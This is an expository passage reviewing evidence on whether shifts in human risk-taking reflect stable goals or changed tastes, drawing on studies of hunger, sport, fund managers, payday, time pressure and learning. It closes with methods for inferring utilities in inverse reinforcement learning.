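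Brooks and Sokol-Hessner (2024), in *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice*, found that past earnings affected risk-taking in the opposite direction from what the budget rule predicts. Their 62 volunteers chose between a sure amount of money and an even chance of roughly double or nothing, up to 240 times. They gambled more when their total winnings were ahead of what they could have expected by that point. Gamblers' willingness to risk recent winnings is known as the house-money effect. The volunteers also gambled more when the amounts on offer had just gone up, which is consistent with the contrast explanation, and less after a large payout on the previous trial.

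These results don't contradict the experiments with targets. Brooks and Sokol-Hessner paid each volunteer for one randomly chosen trial, so total winnings didn't affect anyone's pay and volunteers had no target to be ahead of or behind. But the results do show that past outcomes can affect risk-taking for reasons unrelated to a target. A seller's sales figures would mix the house-money effect with the effect of the target. A seller who gambles after a very good week may be showing the house-money effect, while one who gambles after a bad week may be responding to the target.

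### Hunger and thirst

Experiments on people who are actually hungry give much weaker results than those on Caraco's juncos or on players who are short of points. The juncos and the players are often treated as examples of the same thing, with missing points standing in for missing food. In *State Dependent Valuation* (2013), Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher tested 55 people twice, once after a full lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. The volunteers chose between a small sure reward of money, snacks or water and a chance of a larger one. For two hours afterwards, they could eat and drink only what they had won.

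On average, people chose the lottery 45 per cent of the time when they were full and 49 per cent when they were hungry and thirsty. Levy and colleagues found no sign that hunger made choices more erratic. They also report that in an earlier study by Symmonds and colleagues, people became more averse to monetary risk as a meal filled them up.

The average does not show that people changed in opposite directions. Those who rarely gambled when full gambled more when hungry, while those who often gambled when full gambled less. Some of this would happen anyway, because people with extreme scores on one day tend to be closer to the average on another. But scores were also less spread out when people were hungry, which Levy and colleagues argue chance alone would not produce. Their statistical test overstates this evidence because it compares a thousand resamplings of the data from each session,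 and with that many, even a small difference looks highly significant. If the convergence is real, it counts against any simple link between need and risk-taking, since the same deprivation moved people in opposite directions.

Unchanged values explain the choices about food more easily than those about money. A bag of crackers is worth more to someone who is hungry and cannot leave for two hours, and hunger did raise the value of food relative to money in this experiment. But money could not buy food during those two hours, and no one needed a particular sum. If hunger makes people more willing to gamble for dollars, a shortfall from a target cannot explain it, and a temporary change in their taste for risk becomes a serious possibility. However, the effect on money was the least certain. It fell just short of significance in a simple count of choices and just reached it when Levy and colleagues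 estimated utility curves.

Later experiments disagree about whether fasting affects risk-taking. *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals* (2020) reports that fasting did not change how often 30 people chose one gamble over another, although they responded strongly to changes in the odds and the amounts. In *Gambling on an empty stomach* (2023), 14 hours without food changed people's attitude to risks they had learned about by experience, but not to risks that the experimenters described to them. The main change was that they gambled less when the rewards were high, which is the opposite of the average shift that Levy and colleagues found.

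Researchers may also be measuring hunger wrongly. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (2018) concludes that bodily measurements predict how hunger will affect a person's choices, while people's own ratings of their hunger do not. If so, two people who say they are equally hungry may choose differently because hunger affects them differently, and a learner that relies on what they say would attribute the difference to their values.

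## Risk-taking under real deadlines and shortages

Professional sport has large prizes, written rules and a visible clock, whereas laboratory players compete for small sums and targets set by the experimenter. If a team mainly wants to win, an observer knows its final utility well enough to work out when it should take risks and compare that with what it does.

### Ice-hockey teams that remove their goalkeeper

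An ice-hockey team that is behind late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play*, published in the statistics magazine Chance, gives scoring probabilities for the National Hockey League (NHL) in 2015–16. With both goalkeepers in place, a team has a 0.65 per cent chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Removing its goalkeeper raises the team's chance to 1.97 per cent and its opponents' to 4.3 per cent.

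On average, then, the team loses about 0.14 goals a minute relative to its opponent after removing the goalkeeper. But a defeat by two goals earns the same league points as a defeat by one. With a minute left, a team one goal behind has about a 10 per cent chance of equalising before it concedes again if it removes the goalkeeper, and about 4 per cent if it doesn't. A team with fixed values therefore has reason to take a gamble with a worse average, as does a seller who cannot reach the bonus with sure deals.

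Coaches nearly always take this gamble. *Analytics with Alison*, a column on the NHL's website, cites Meghan Hall's study of the 2013–14 to 2019–20 seasons, which found that teams trailing in the last two minutes removed the goalkeeper 98 per cent of the time. Random error could not produce such consistent behaviour. A lasting change in preferences doesn't explain it either, because the goalkeeper returns once the team has equalised.

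A temporary taste for risk is harder to exclude, but the timing of coaches' decisions is evidence against it. According to iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*, *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) reports, from a model, that a team should remove its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is one goal behind, and with 13 minutes left if it is two behind. Coaches had traditionally waited until the last minute or so. At the rates above, and ignoring later comebacks, a team one goal behind has about a 29 per cent chance of equalising before it concedes if it removes its goalkeeper with 6:10 left, against 23 per cent if it waits for the last minute. If being behind had made coaches enjoy gambling, they would be expected to remove the goalkeeper too early, but they did so several minutes too late.

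Coaches have since begun to pull their goaltenders earlier. Yost (2018), in *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders*, attributes the change to the spread of data analysis. A preference learner that assumed coaches had always known the odds would infer that they had become more risk-prone over a few seasons, when they had probably just learned the odds. It might also be wrong about what coaches want, since a coach whose team concedes into an empty net looks foolish and may reasonably care about that as well as about league points.

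### Weightlifters close to a medal

A weightlifter chooses how large a risk to take and has to announce it, whereas a hockey coach chooses only when to take one. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 lifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts towards the final score. Before each attempt, the lifter names a weight. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the attempt succeeds, but the lifter is more likely to fail, so it is the riskier choice.

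Lifters took the most risk when they were slightly behind. In sixth place, a lifter named at least 1.8 kg more than in first place, about half the usual increase between attempts. Further down the ranking the extra weight shrank, and beyond seventeenth place it disappeared. Between neighbouring ranks, the weight changed most from first to second place and from third to fourth, where the rewards also change most. Lifters also named 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival ahead was far away and the rival behind was close.

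Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter's choices at different moments in the same competition, so differences in ability or boldness between lifters cannot explain the pattern. A lasting change of taste cannot explain it either, because lifters' risk-taking changes as their ranks move up and down during the competition. Carelessness would not produce a jump in risk-taking at the medal cutoff.

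The fall in risk-taking below sixth place is especially useful because it resembles the case of the seller who is 30,000 short with one appointment left. If being behind made risk attractive in itself, a lifter in fifteenth place should take at least as much risk as one in sixth. Lifters there take less, as one would expect of people who gamble only when success might gain them something. The fall is also consistent with a taste for risk that comes from being close to a medal, and partly consistent with changed odds. Lifting the same weight, a lifter is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. That difference is about the same as the effect of taking 10 kg off the bar, and it gives leaders a reason to name lighter weights even if they have no lead to protect. But the chance of success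 keeps rising further down the ranking, while the named weights start to fall, so pressure cannot explain the whole pattern.

Coaches and athletes told Genakos and Pagliero that the coach typically picks the weight and the lifter concentrates on lifting it. A learner that treated the announced weights as evidence of the lifter's values would therefore often be learning about the coach instead.

### Fund managers who are behind in June

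Mutual fund managers face a weaker version of the same contest. They usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, and new money goes disproportionately to the funds at the top of the annual rankings. A manager who is behind at mid-year might therefore take more risk in the second half to catch up. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this idea on 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were ahead.

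The finding depends on how researchers measure volatility. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, reports that the pattern in monthly returns disappears in daily returns, which give much more precise estimates. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that ranking funds by their returns up to June also sorts them by how much risk they took up to June. Because unusually high or low risk tends to drift back to normal, managers can appear to react to the ranking even if none has. Schwarz corrected for this and still found that managers who were behind took more risk.

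The prediction itself also needed revising, because much of the earlier theory considered only two competitors. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) shows that with more competitors, managers who care only about winning should all gamble, except a leader who is far enough ahead. Suppose a leader has two equal rivals, both taking as much risk as they can. If the lead is tiny, a leader who takes no risk wins only when both rivals have below-average luck, which happens a quarter of the time, while a leader who gambles as they do wins a third of the time. If the lead is as large as one standard deviation of a rival's return, playing safe wins 71 per cent of the time and gambling 63 per cent.

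Chen and colleagues tested this on daily fund returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 fund-year observations. Funds in the top fifth of their category in June cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. They cut it more when their lead was larger and as December approached. This fits the model well. But funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points more than the middle, when under the model they should have kept gambling. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with very poor results may fear for their jobs.

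*The who and how of hedge fund risk shifting*, a 2024 working paper, finds that hedge funds with the worst and the best mid-year performance both raised their volatility.

All of these results are consistent with unchanged values if trailing managers who gamble are chasing new money and those who play safe are protecting their jobs. Because this explanation fits both gambling and caution, the fund studies are much weaker evidence than the weightlifting study, where everyone knows in advance which places earn medals. Comparing each fund with itself earlier in the year removes fixed differences between managers, and random error would not grow with a fund's lead. But if a bad half-year temporarily changed a manager's tastes and frightened them into caution, they would look just like a manager calmly protecting a job.

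### Before and after payday

Many households run short of money just before payday. This setting has no explicit target, so researchers don't know the final utility. They can still test whether people's attitude to risk changes over the pay cycle, and two careful studies have produced different results.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 and randomly assigned them to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The typical person surveyed before payday had spent 20 to 33 per cent less over the previous week than the typical person surveyed after it. Some participants chose between six gambles that ranged from a sure $28 to an even chance of $72 or nothing. Others made 25 choices about how to divide money between two investments. The two groups took almost the same amount of risk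 in both tasks. Their investment choices were also equally consistent, so being short of money had not made people noticeably more careless.

Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor*, used a survey of older Americans whose interviews happened to fall before or after their monthly Social Security payment. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a safe job and one with an even chance of doubling their lifetime income or cutting it by some fraction. Among 527 people who got more than half of their household income from Social Security, those interviewed in the week before payday were more willing to take risks than those interviewed in the week after. A Japanese survey of 2,728 older people showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

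| | Carvalho and colleagues | Akesaka and colleagues, US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 49 and 56 in the two studies | 69 |
| Gambles | Small sums, with real payment for some participants | Lifetime income, hypothetical |
| Timing of the "before" answers | Typically 2.4 days before payday in the first study and 6.3 in the second | In the last week before payday |
| Difference before payday | None detected | More risk-prone by 0.43 standard deviations |

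Carvalho and colleagues had enough participants to detect the effect. In their second study, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations would have changed the share of money in the cheaper investment by about five percentage points, and their estimate rules out a change of more than about one and a half. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In the American survey, willingness to take risks rose through the month and peaked just before payday, but most people in Carvalho and colleagues' second study answered almost a week before payday. Their first study was closer to payday, but about 30 per cent of the "before" group started the survey only after the money had arrived.

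Akesaka and colleagues suggest that older people are more vulnerable to the strain of running short of money. The Americans who relied on Social Security were 8 percentage points more likely to report feeling depressed before payday than after it, although the evidence for this is weak. In a separate Japanese survey, pensioners were more anxious about money before payday and more likely to place themselves near the bottom of society.

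The type of gamble probably matters most for interpreting the results. With small sums, a person whose values haven't changed might take less risk before payday because they can't afford a loss, or more because only a win would cover a bill. With lifetime income, the same person should give the same answer before and after payday, because a pension payment that arrives on schedule in three days hardly affects the total. The shift that Akesaka and colleagues found therefore looks more like a temporary change of taste, unless people were answering a question about their present worries. Akesaka and colleagues note that one could also describe the shift as a stable preference that depends on income, but that it is hard to say which facts should count as part of the state.

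More random answers could also have produced the shift. About half of the Americans gave the most cautious answer available, so answering more randomly would have raised their average willingness to take risks. This explanation is less likely because scores on memory and arithmetic tests did not fall before payday. Richer pensioners showed no shift, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), so this contrast is also weaker than it first appears.

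Carvalho and colleagues' survey contains a clearer example of choices changing while values stay the same. People were more eager before payday than after it to receive money immediately instead of four weeks later. If shortage had made them more impatient in general, they should also have been more eager to put off work, but they were no more likely to choose a longer questionnaire later over a shorter one soon. Immediate cash was probably more useful to people who were running out of it.

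### When missing the rent is the threshold

Poverty can make some people more cautious and others more willing to gamble, and an average can hide this difference. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, propose a "desperation threshold", based on the idea that people cannot satisfy some basic needs in part. For example, a tenant who pays only three-quarters of the rent can lose the whole flat. Suppose the rent is 800 euros and someone offers an even bet of 50 euros. A tenant with 820 euros should refuse, because losing would put the flat at risk. A tenant with 770 should accept, because winning would cover the rent. The tenants should choose differently even though both want to keep the flat.

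The same researchers tested the model in the United Kingdom and France in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025). Scimex's *Poor decisions*, a summary for journalists, reports that the study followed 472 people over 12 months and linked poverty with both avoiding and taking risks. *Propositions/Stellingen* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a list of claims that accompanies a doctoral thesis on the model, states that poverty splits a population into people who barely make ends meet and avoid risks, and desperate people who take them.

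If that is right, Carvalho and colleagues could have found no average change at payday even though many people's choices changed. As money ran out, some would have fallen below their threshold and started gambling, while others would have come closer to it from above and grown more cautious. Comparing how widely people's choices varied before and after payday would help check this.

A link between poverty and gambling has other possible causes, however. People who already like risk may become poor by losing money. Following individuals for a year helps rule this out if the same person starts to gamble after falling below the threshold and stops after recovering. Even then, fear or desperation could have temporarily changed what the person wants. The threshold is also hard for an observer to identify, since one household may be trying to pay the rent and another to avoid borrowing from a relative.

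Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, compared the model with people's accounts of living in poverty. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first, as predicted. Risky or antisocial acts such as cheating and stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship, when people had no outside support. The model's prediction of caution therefore seems to apply to many more people than its prediction of desperate risk-taking. Access to help also matters, so a learner that records a person's bank balance but not whether relatives or friends can help them leaves out part of the state.

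### Changes that last for years

Researchers look for lasting changes of taste by measuring the same people's attitudes to risk again after months or years. In a 2018 review, the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch concluded that these attitudes are moderately stable: people who are more cautious than others tend to remain so, but far from always. Akesaka and colleagues adapt a diagram from that review in which a shock can permanently shift a person's baseline, while smaller changes, like those around payday, are temporary.

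People's scores on a test of risk attitude can shift over time even if their values have not, because the test has measurement error. Suppose scores correlate at 0.6 when people retake the test after a week, too soon for many of them to have changed. If the correlation after five years is 0.5, the underlying attitudes correlate at about 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and most of the apparent instability is measurement error. The correlation can also stay high when people have changed, because a crisis that made everyone equally more cautious would leave their order the same.

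Studies disagree about whether disasters make people take more or fewer risks. In 2015, Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah reported that Indonesian villagers who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake chose safer gambles. Chie Hanaoka and colleagues found in 2018 that men in the areas of Japan where the 2011 earthquake was strongest had become more willing to take risks and remained so five years later. The evidence on violence conflicts too. Maarten Voors and colleagues found more risk-taking in the communities of Burundi that had suffered more from civil war, whereas Michael Callen and colleagues found that recalling a frightening experience strengthened the preference for certainty among Afghans who had lived through attacks. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed this literature in 2015 and found no consistent pattern.

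Of these studies, the Japanese one is the strongest evidence of a lasting change. It measured the same people before and after the earthquake, so earlier differences between regions cannot explain the result, and a passing mood is unlikely to last five years. It is less able to rule out changes in people's circumstances or expectations. The Indonesian villagers who had been through a disaster, for example, thought another one more likely, and a person who expects more danger from nature has good reason to accept less of it elsewhere, even if their values have not changed. Studies that begin only after a war have a further problem, because the people who fled or died may have differed from those who stayed.

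Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank in 2007, before the 2008 financial crisis, and again in 2009. The clients had become much more risk-averse, and changes in their wealth and expected income did not account for this. In a laboratory experiment, students who watched a scene from a horror film also became more cautious, which suggests that fear may have been responsible. But fear can fade, and the 2009 survey could not show whether the clients would return to their old attitudes once the crisis was over.

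## Ruling out haste, error and learning

On the last afternoon of the month, the seller may have one appointment left and only a minute to decide what to offer. People call both time pressure. The number of choices left affects what each option can achieve, so the energy budget rule applies to it. The time available for each choice affects how well the seller compares the options, but not which one is better. A currency trader with two seconds per trade and thousands of trades left is in a hurry, but the budget rule gives that trader no reason to gamble.

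Some experiments combine time pressure with a goal. In Wyszynski and Diederich's experiment, for example, players had a minimum to protect over 104 trials and at most three seconds for each trial. To interpret such results, we need to know how haste alone affects choices.

### How mistakes can look like a taste for risk

Suppose haste makes people choose at random between a riskier and a safer option in half of their decisions. Someone who normally picks the riskier option 40 per cent of the time would then pick it ½ × 40 + ½ × 50 = 45 per cent of the time and seem less risk-averse. Someone who normally picks it 70 per cent of the time would fall to 60 per cent and seem more risk-averse, though neither person's values have changed.

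Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, separate error from taste with a model that has a parameter for each. The utility of a gamble is

U = EV + β × SD,

where EV is its average payoff and SD is the standard deviation of its payoffs. A negative β means that the person is risk-averse. The chance of choosing gamble y over gamble x is

Φ((U(y) − U(x))/θ),

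where Φ is the normal probability used earlier. The larger θ is, the less consistent the person is, and the closer the choice comes to a coin flip.

The two parameters affect choices differently. The table shows how often the model predicts that someone will choose each of two gambles over a sure 5.

| Gamble | Unhurried (β = −0.4, θ = 2) | More error (θ = 4) | More taste for risk (β = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
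| Even chance of 0 or 12 | 24% | 36% | 46% |
| Even chance of 0 or 20 | 69% | 60% | 93% |

Error and a greater taste for risk both make a person take poor gambles more often, so an experimenter who offers only poor gambles cannot tell them apart. The experimenter also needs to offer good gambles, which people take less often because of error but more often because of a greater taste for risk.

In Olschewski and Rieskamp's first experiment, 43 current or former students saw 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with 2. Two seconds left little time for thought, since people in a pretest needed a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain amounts was larger. In the second experiment, 60 students had time limits based on their own practice times, 4.1 seconds on average, and many of the gambles had four possible outcomes instead of two.

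| | First experiment, 30 seconds | First experiment, 2 seconds | Second experiment, 30 seconds | Second experiment, about 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble chosen | 36% | 40% | 34% | 38% |
| θ (higher means less consistent) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Estimated share of people using a simpler strategy | 4% | 23% | 21% | 38% |

People took the riskier gamble more often when hurried, and their choices became less consistent. The risk parameter β showed no systematic change in either experiment under any of three formulas for error. The estimates are still compatible with a modest change. At the edge of the 95 per cent intervals, haste would have reduced risk aversion by about a third in the first experiment and a fifth in the second.

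The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better for anyone who wants more money, whatever their attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3.3 per cent of the time without pressure and 9.7 per cent with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the figures were 16.8 and 22.5 per cent. A growing taste for risk would have made people choose the worse gamble less often when it was safer, so the increase is good evidence of error.

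### Simpler strategies

Hurried people may also change how they decide. Olschewski and Rieskamp allowed for strategies that compare two gambles one outcome at a time and stop at the first clear difference. Someone who compares the worst outcomes first will choose a gamble on 40 or 60 over a gamble on 10 or 200, because 40 is more than 10, and never consider the 200. This person looks very risk-averse but hasn't weighed the risk. Unlike dynamic prospect theory, which also simplifies the decision, these shortcuts don't use a target.

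The increase in simpler strategies was statistically clear only in the first experiment. It also does little to explain why people took more risks. The model had three possible starting points (the worst, best or most likely outcome). The worst outcome fitted best, and starting there usually favours the safer gamble. People who kept weighing all the outcomes also became less consistent.

A weakness of the model is that θ absorbs whatever the utility formula leaves out. If haste made people care more about rare, very large wins, part of that change might appear as error under a formula based only on the average and the spread. The extra choices of plainly worse gambles make it unlikely that all the added noise reflected taste, but some of it could have.

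### People who run out of time

When someone misses a time limit, the experimenter doesn't learn what they would have chosen. If the people who miss it differ from the rest, leaving them out changes the average even when nobody's behaviour changes. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* by having the same 379 people choose with and without a tight limit. The limit covered a set of 12 choices, so people had to divide their time among them, as the seller does on a busy last day. Ninety people ran out of time in at least one set.

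In one type of set, each pair contained a gamble that offered only losses and another that offered a possible gain but was worse on average. The 289 people who finished within the tight time limit chose the possible gain 61 per cent of the time, both with and without time pressure. The 90 who ran out of time under the tight limit chose it 47 per cent of the time without time pressure, which brought the unhurried average for everyone down to 57 per cent. Comparing that average with the hurried choices of only those who finished would wrongly suggest that haste makes people chase gains.

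Kocher and colleagues compare people with themselves and look separately at ten early choices that nearly everyone answered, rather than adjusting the averages with a statistical correction. On those choices, people picked gambles with about the same average payoff with and without the tight time limit, whether or not they later ran out of time. This suggests that people kept to their usual way of choosing until time grew short. It is weaker evidence about severe pressure, because the early choices were the least hurried.

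The problem is hard to avoid. Of 15 earlier experiments, Kocher and colleagues flag six for possible selection and six for time limits too loose to put people under much pressure.

### Experiments that disagree

Studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or decreases risk-taking. Belli and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, collected 213 effects from 83 papers and found that 38.5 per cent were towards more risk-taking and 61.5 per cent towards less. They attribute part of the disagreement to differences in the tasks, such as whether people read about the odds or learned them from experience. Error could explain another part, since it can raise or lower the share of risky choices.

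*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) is the most serious challenge to the view that haste adds only error. It reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some people had at most 7 seconds to choose between a sure amount and an even gamble, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled less over gains (61 per cent against 67) and more over losses (53 against 46). Kirchler and colleagues also estimated error and risk attitude separately, and found both differed between the groups.

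Error alone does not easily explain some of these results. In the American sample, people gambled over losses 54 per cent of the time after a wait and 63 per cent under the time limit, but mistakes made at the same rate in every choice would have moved the figure towards 50 per cent. Dropouts are also an unlikely explanation, because people in the hurried groups missed only about 3 to 6 per cent of their choices.

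However, this comparison is between people who were hurried and people who were made to wait. One of the Austrian experiments added a group with no time rule. Over losses, this group gambled 45 per cent of the time, the same as the hurried group, while the group that had to wait gambled 40 per cent of the time. Waiting seems to have made people more cautious about losses, while haste seems to have had no effect. Over gains, the hurried group gambled somewhat less than the group with no rule (60 per cent against 64), but the difference in estimated risk attitude was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The study therefore gives only weak evidence that haste changes people's taste for risk from what it is in ordinary, unhurried choice.

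The earlier *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher and two colleagues, 2013) found that time pressure made people more risk-averse about losses and had no effect on their risk attitude towards gains. Kirchler and colleagues point out that its experiments were smaller, used a 4-second limit and did not separate error from risk attitude. The last objection also applies to *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023), in which 38 students bet either 10 or 50 units of money. The students chose the larger bet more often with one second to decide than with two or three. But Lin and Jia never told them the odds, so the students may also have been learning as they went.

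### People who are still learning

Learning the odds can also change people's choices, as it probably did for the hockey coaches. Suppose a new seller wants the highest average sales and believes that long shots succeed one time in ten. A long shot then seems worth 2,000 euros, less than the 5,000 from a sure deal. Suppose also that this first guess carries as much weight as ten observed cases. If the seller then sees colleagues win six of 15 large orders, the estimate rises to (1 + 6)/(10 + 15), or 28 per cent. A long shot now seems worth 5,600 euros, so the seller switches to long shots. Because the new belief persists, so does the switch, and a time-varying reward model could record it as a lasting change of taste.

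Standard inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake because it assumes that the person's policy, their rule for choosing in each situation, stays fixed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) instead look for a reward function that explains how the policy changes.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulate a learner for each candidate reward function. The learner starts with no knowledge and updates its estimates after every round. They then give more probability to the candidates whose simulated learner would have been likely to make the observed choices.

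A learner's choices can even reveal more about preferences than an expert's. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability, an expert knows that the choice of button makes no difference, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, and one who switches probably prefers bananas. This is the win–stay, lose–shift habit again, and here an observer can use it to infer what the person regards as a win.

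Giles and Chan tested the method on simulated learners in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 per cent. When the program wrongly treated a learner as fixed, the true reward function's probability was barely above 4 per cent after 181 rounds. Treating a fixed chooser as a learner worked just as badly. The program usually did better when it treated learners as learners, even with one setting of the learning rule wrong. Treating a learner as fixed did the most harm in the earliest rounds, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before collecting data.

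Other methods require more information about how the person learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) began to recover the shape of a simulated agent's reward function from the first 750 of its 5,000 training episodes. But they assumed a particular update rule and a known learning rate, and nobody knows either for a seller.

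There are also limits that more data can't remove. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as such a learner by copying its last choice in each state. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the learner values every option. A seller who settles on sure deals may prefer them slightly or strongly, and an observer who doesn't know which can't predict what it would take to make the seller switch.

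An observer can better infer the strength of a preference if the learner keeps making mistakes, and makes them more often between options of similar value. In the model that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, if a person who has finished learning picks A three times as often as B, they value A more by (ln 3)/c, where c measures the consistency of their choices. The difference is 1.1 if c is 1 and 0.55 if c is 2. The method takes c as known, so an observer who gets c wrong will also get the strength of the preference wrong.

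Learning can also be used to explain any change in behaviour. Giles and Chan note that their formulation technically allows this, so they consider only reasonable learning rules. Anyone who attributes the seller's long shots to learning should likewise say what the seller observed and how it should have changed their estimate of the odds.

### Checks before a claim about preferences

Before concluding that someone's preferences have changed, a researcher can run these checks:

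- Vary the number of choices left and the seconds for each choice separately. If people with few choices left take more risk even when they have plenty of time to think, haste isn't the cause.
- Include pairs in which one option is better whatever the person's attitude to risk, and count how often people choose the worse one.
- Offer gambles that the person usually accepts as well as gambles they usually refuse. Random error should move both shares towards half.
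- Estimate consistency and risk attitude together, then see whether the answer survives a different error formula and an allowance for simpler strategies.
- Compare people with themselves, report every missed choice, and repeat the comparison on choices that nearly everyone answered.
- Ask people what they think the odds are, before and after the change. Where possible, let them practise until their choices settle.

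Sales records rarely contain test questions like these, but they may contain other signs of haste. If wrong prices and double bookings are no more common in the last week of the month than in the first, carelessness is a less likely explanation for the long shots. The seller's sales forecasts may also show whether their estimate of the odds has changed.

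## Fitting the two explanations to recorded choices

Suppose a player of the points game passes all these checks. The player has plenty of time, knows the odds and rarely makes mistakes. When 2 points short, the player takes the sure point if two choices are left, but gambles on getting 0 or 2 if only one is left. An observer with records of dozens of such rounds wants to know whether the player's values differ between the two situations.

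A fixed target fits the recorded choices perfectly. In the backward-induction table, the player's choice raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points with two choices left and by 50 with one left.

A changing taste also fits the recorded choices perfectly. Suppose the player ignores the target and values x points from a single choice at x^α. The sure point is worth 1 and the gamble ½ × 2^α, so the player prefers the gamble whenever α is above 1. If α is 0.5 with two choices left, the gamble is worth 0.71 and the player takes the sure point. If α is 2 with one choice left, the gamble is worth 2 and the player takes it.

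The two explanations can predict the same occasional mistakes. Suppose the player picks the better option 95 per cent of the time when its advantage is 0.25, and 99.8 per cent of the time when its advantage is 0.5. Those are the advantages in the two situations for someone who cares only about the target, but exponents of 0.585 and 1.585 produce exactly the same advantages, and so the same mistakes. The changing exponent could also match almost any other pattern of mistakes, while the target model is more restricted because, with a single level of consistency, it implies fewer mistakes on the last choice.

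Statisticians often handle such ties by penalising models for each adjustable number. That would favour the fixed target here, provided that the observer already knows what the target is. But the player's actual motives may not be simple, so the simpler model could be wrong. More rounds of the same game wouldn't help much either. Suppose the exponent is 0.585 whenever the gap is no larger than the number of choices left, and 1.585 otherwise. A player who gambles when behind in this way would choose the same option as a player with the fixed target wherever one option is clearly better for reaching it. The observer therefore can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right, and needs new choices for which the two explanations predict different options.

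### One utility over the total

Methods that keep values fixed must attribute the player's switch to the situation. Early work on risk-sensitive IRL, which infers attitudes to risk as well as goals, mostly did not try to do this. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) modelled people with prospect theory's value curves. Exponents below 1 give the usual caution about gains and risk-taking about losses, and exponents above 1 reverse the pattern. They demonstrated the method on a simulated grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes.

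The agent in that model chooses based only on its current state. If the state leaves out past earnings, the agent behaves the same whether it is ahead or behind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that other risk-sensitive methods for MDPs share this limitation. In their example, someone chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Many people would gamble if they had already earned 1,000 euros, but take the sure 50 if they had earned nothing.

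Their own model has two parts. A reward function r describes the task, such as the points from each choice, and a utility function U describes how much the person values each possible total. The person acts so as to maximise

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where E is the average over chance events and H is the number of choices. A straight-line U makes the person risk-neutral. A curved one works like the bird's value curve, so an S-shaped U makes the person's attitude to risk depend on where the total is likely to end up. U has no effect when nothing is left to chance, since everyone then simply takes the largest total.

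Lazzati and Metelli find the best behaviour by enlarging the state to include the reward earned so far, an idea from the mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder. Each payoff raises the running total, and the person receives nothing until the end, when they receive U of the total. Ordinary backward induction then gives the best choice at every step. In the points game, the running total determines the gap and the step number determines how many choices are left, so the model can explain the player's switch with one unchanging utility.

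### What one environment leaves open

Usually, many utility functions explain the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all such functions the feasible set, and the points game is simple enough that we can work it out. Let finishing 2 points short be worth 0, finishing 1 point short be worth a, and reaching the target exactly be worth 1, and let each point beyond the target add b.

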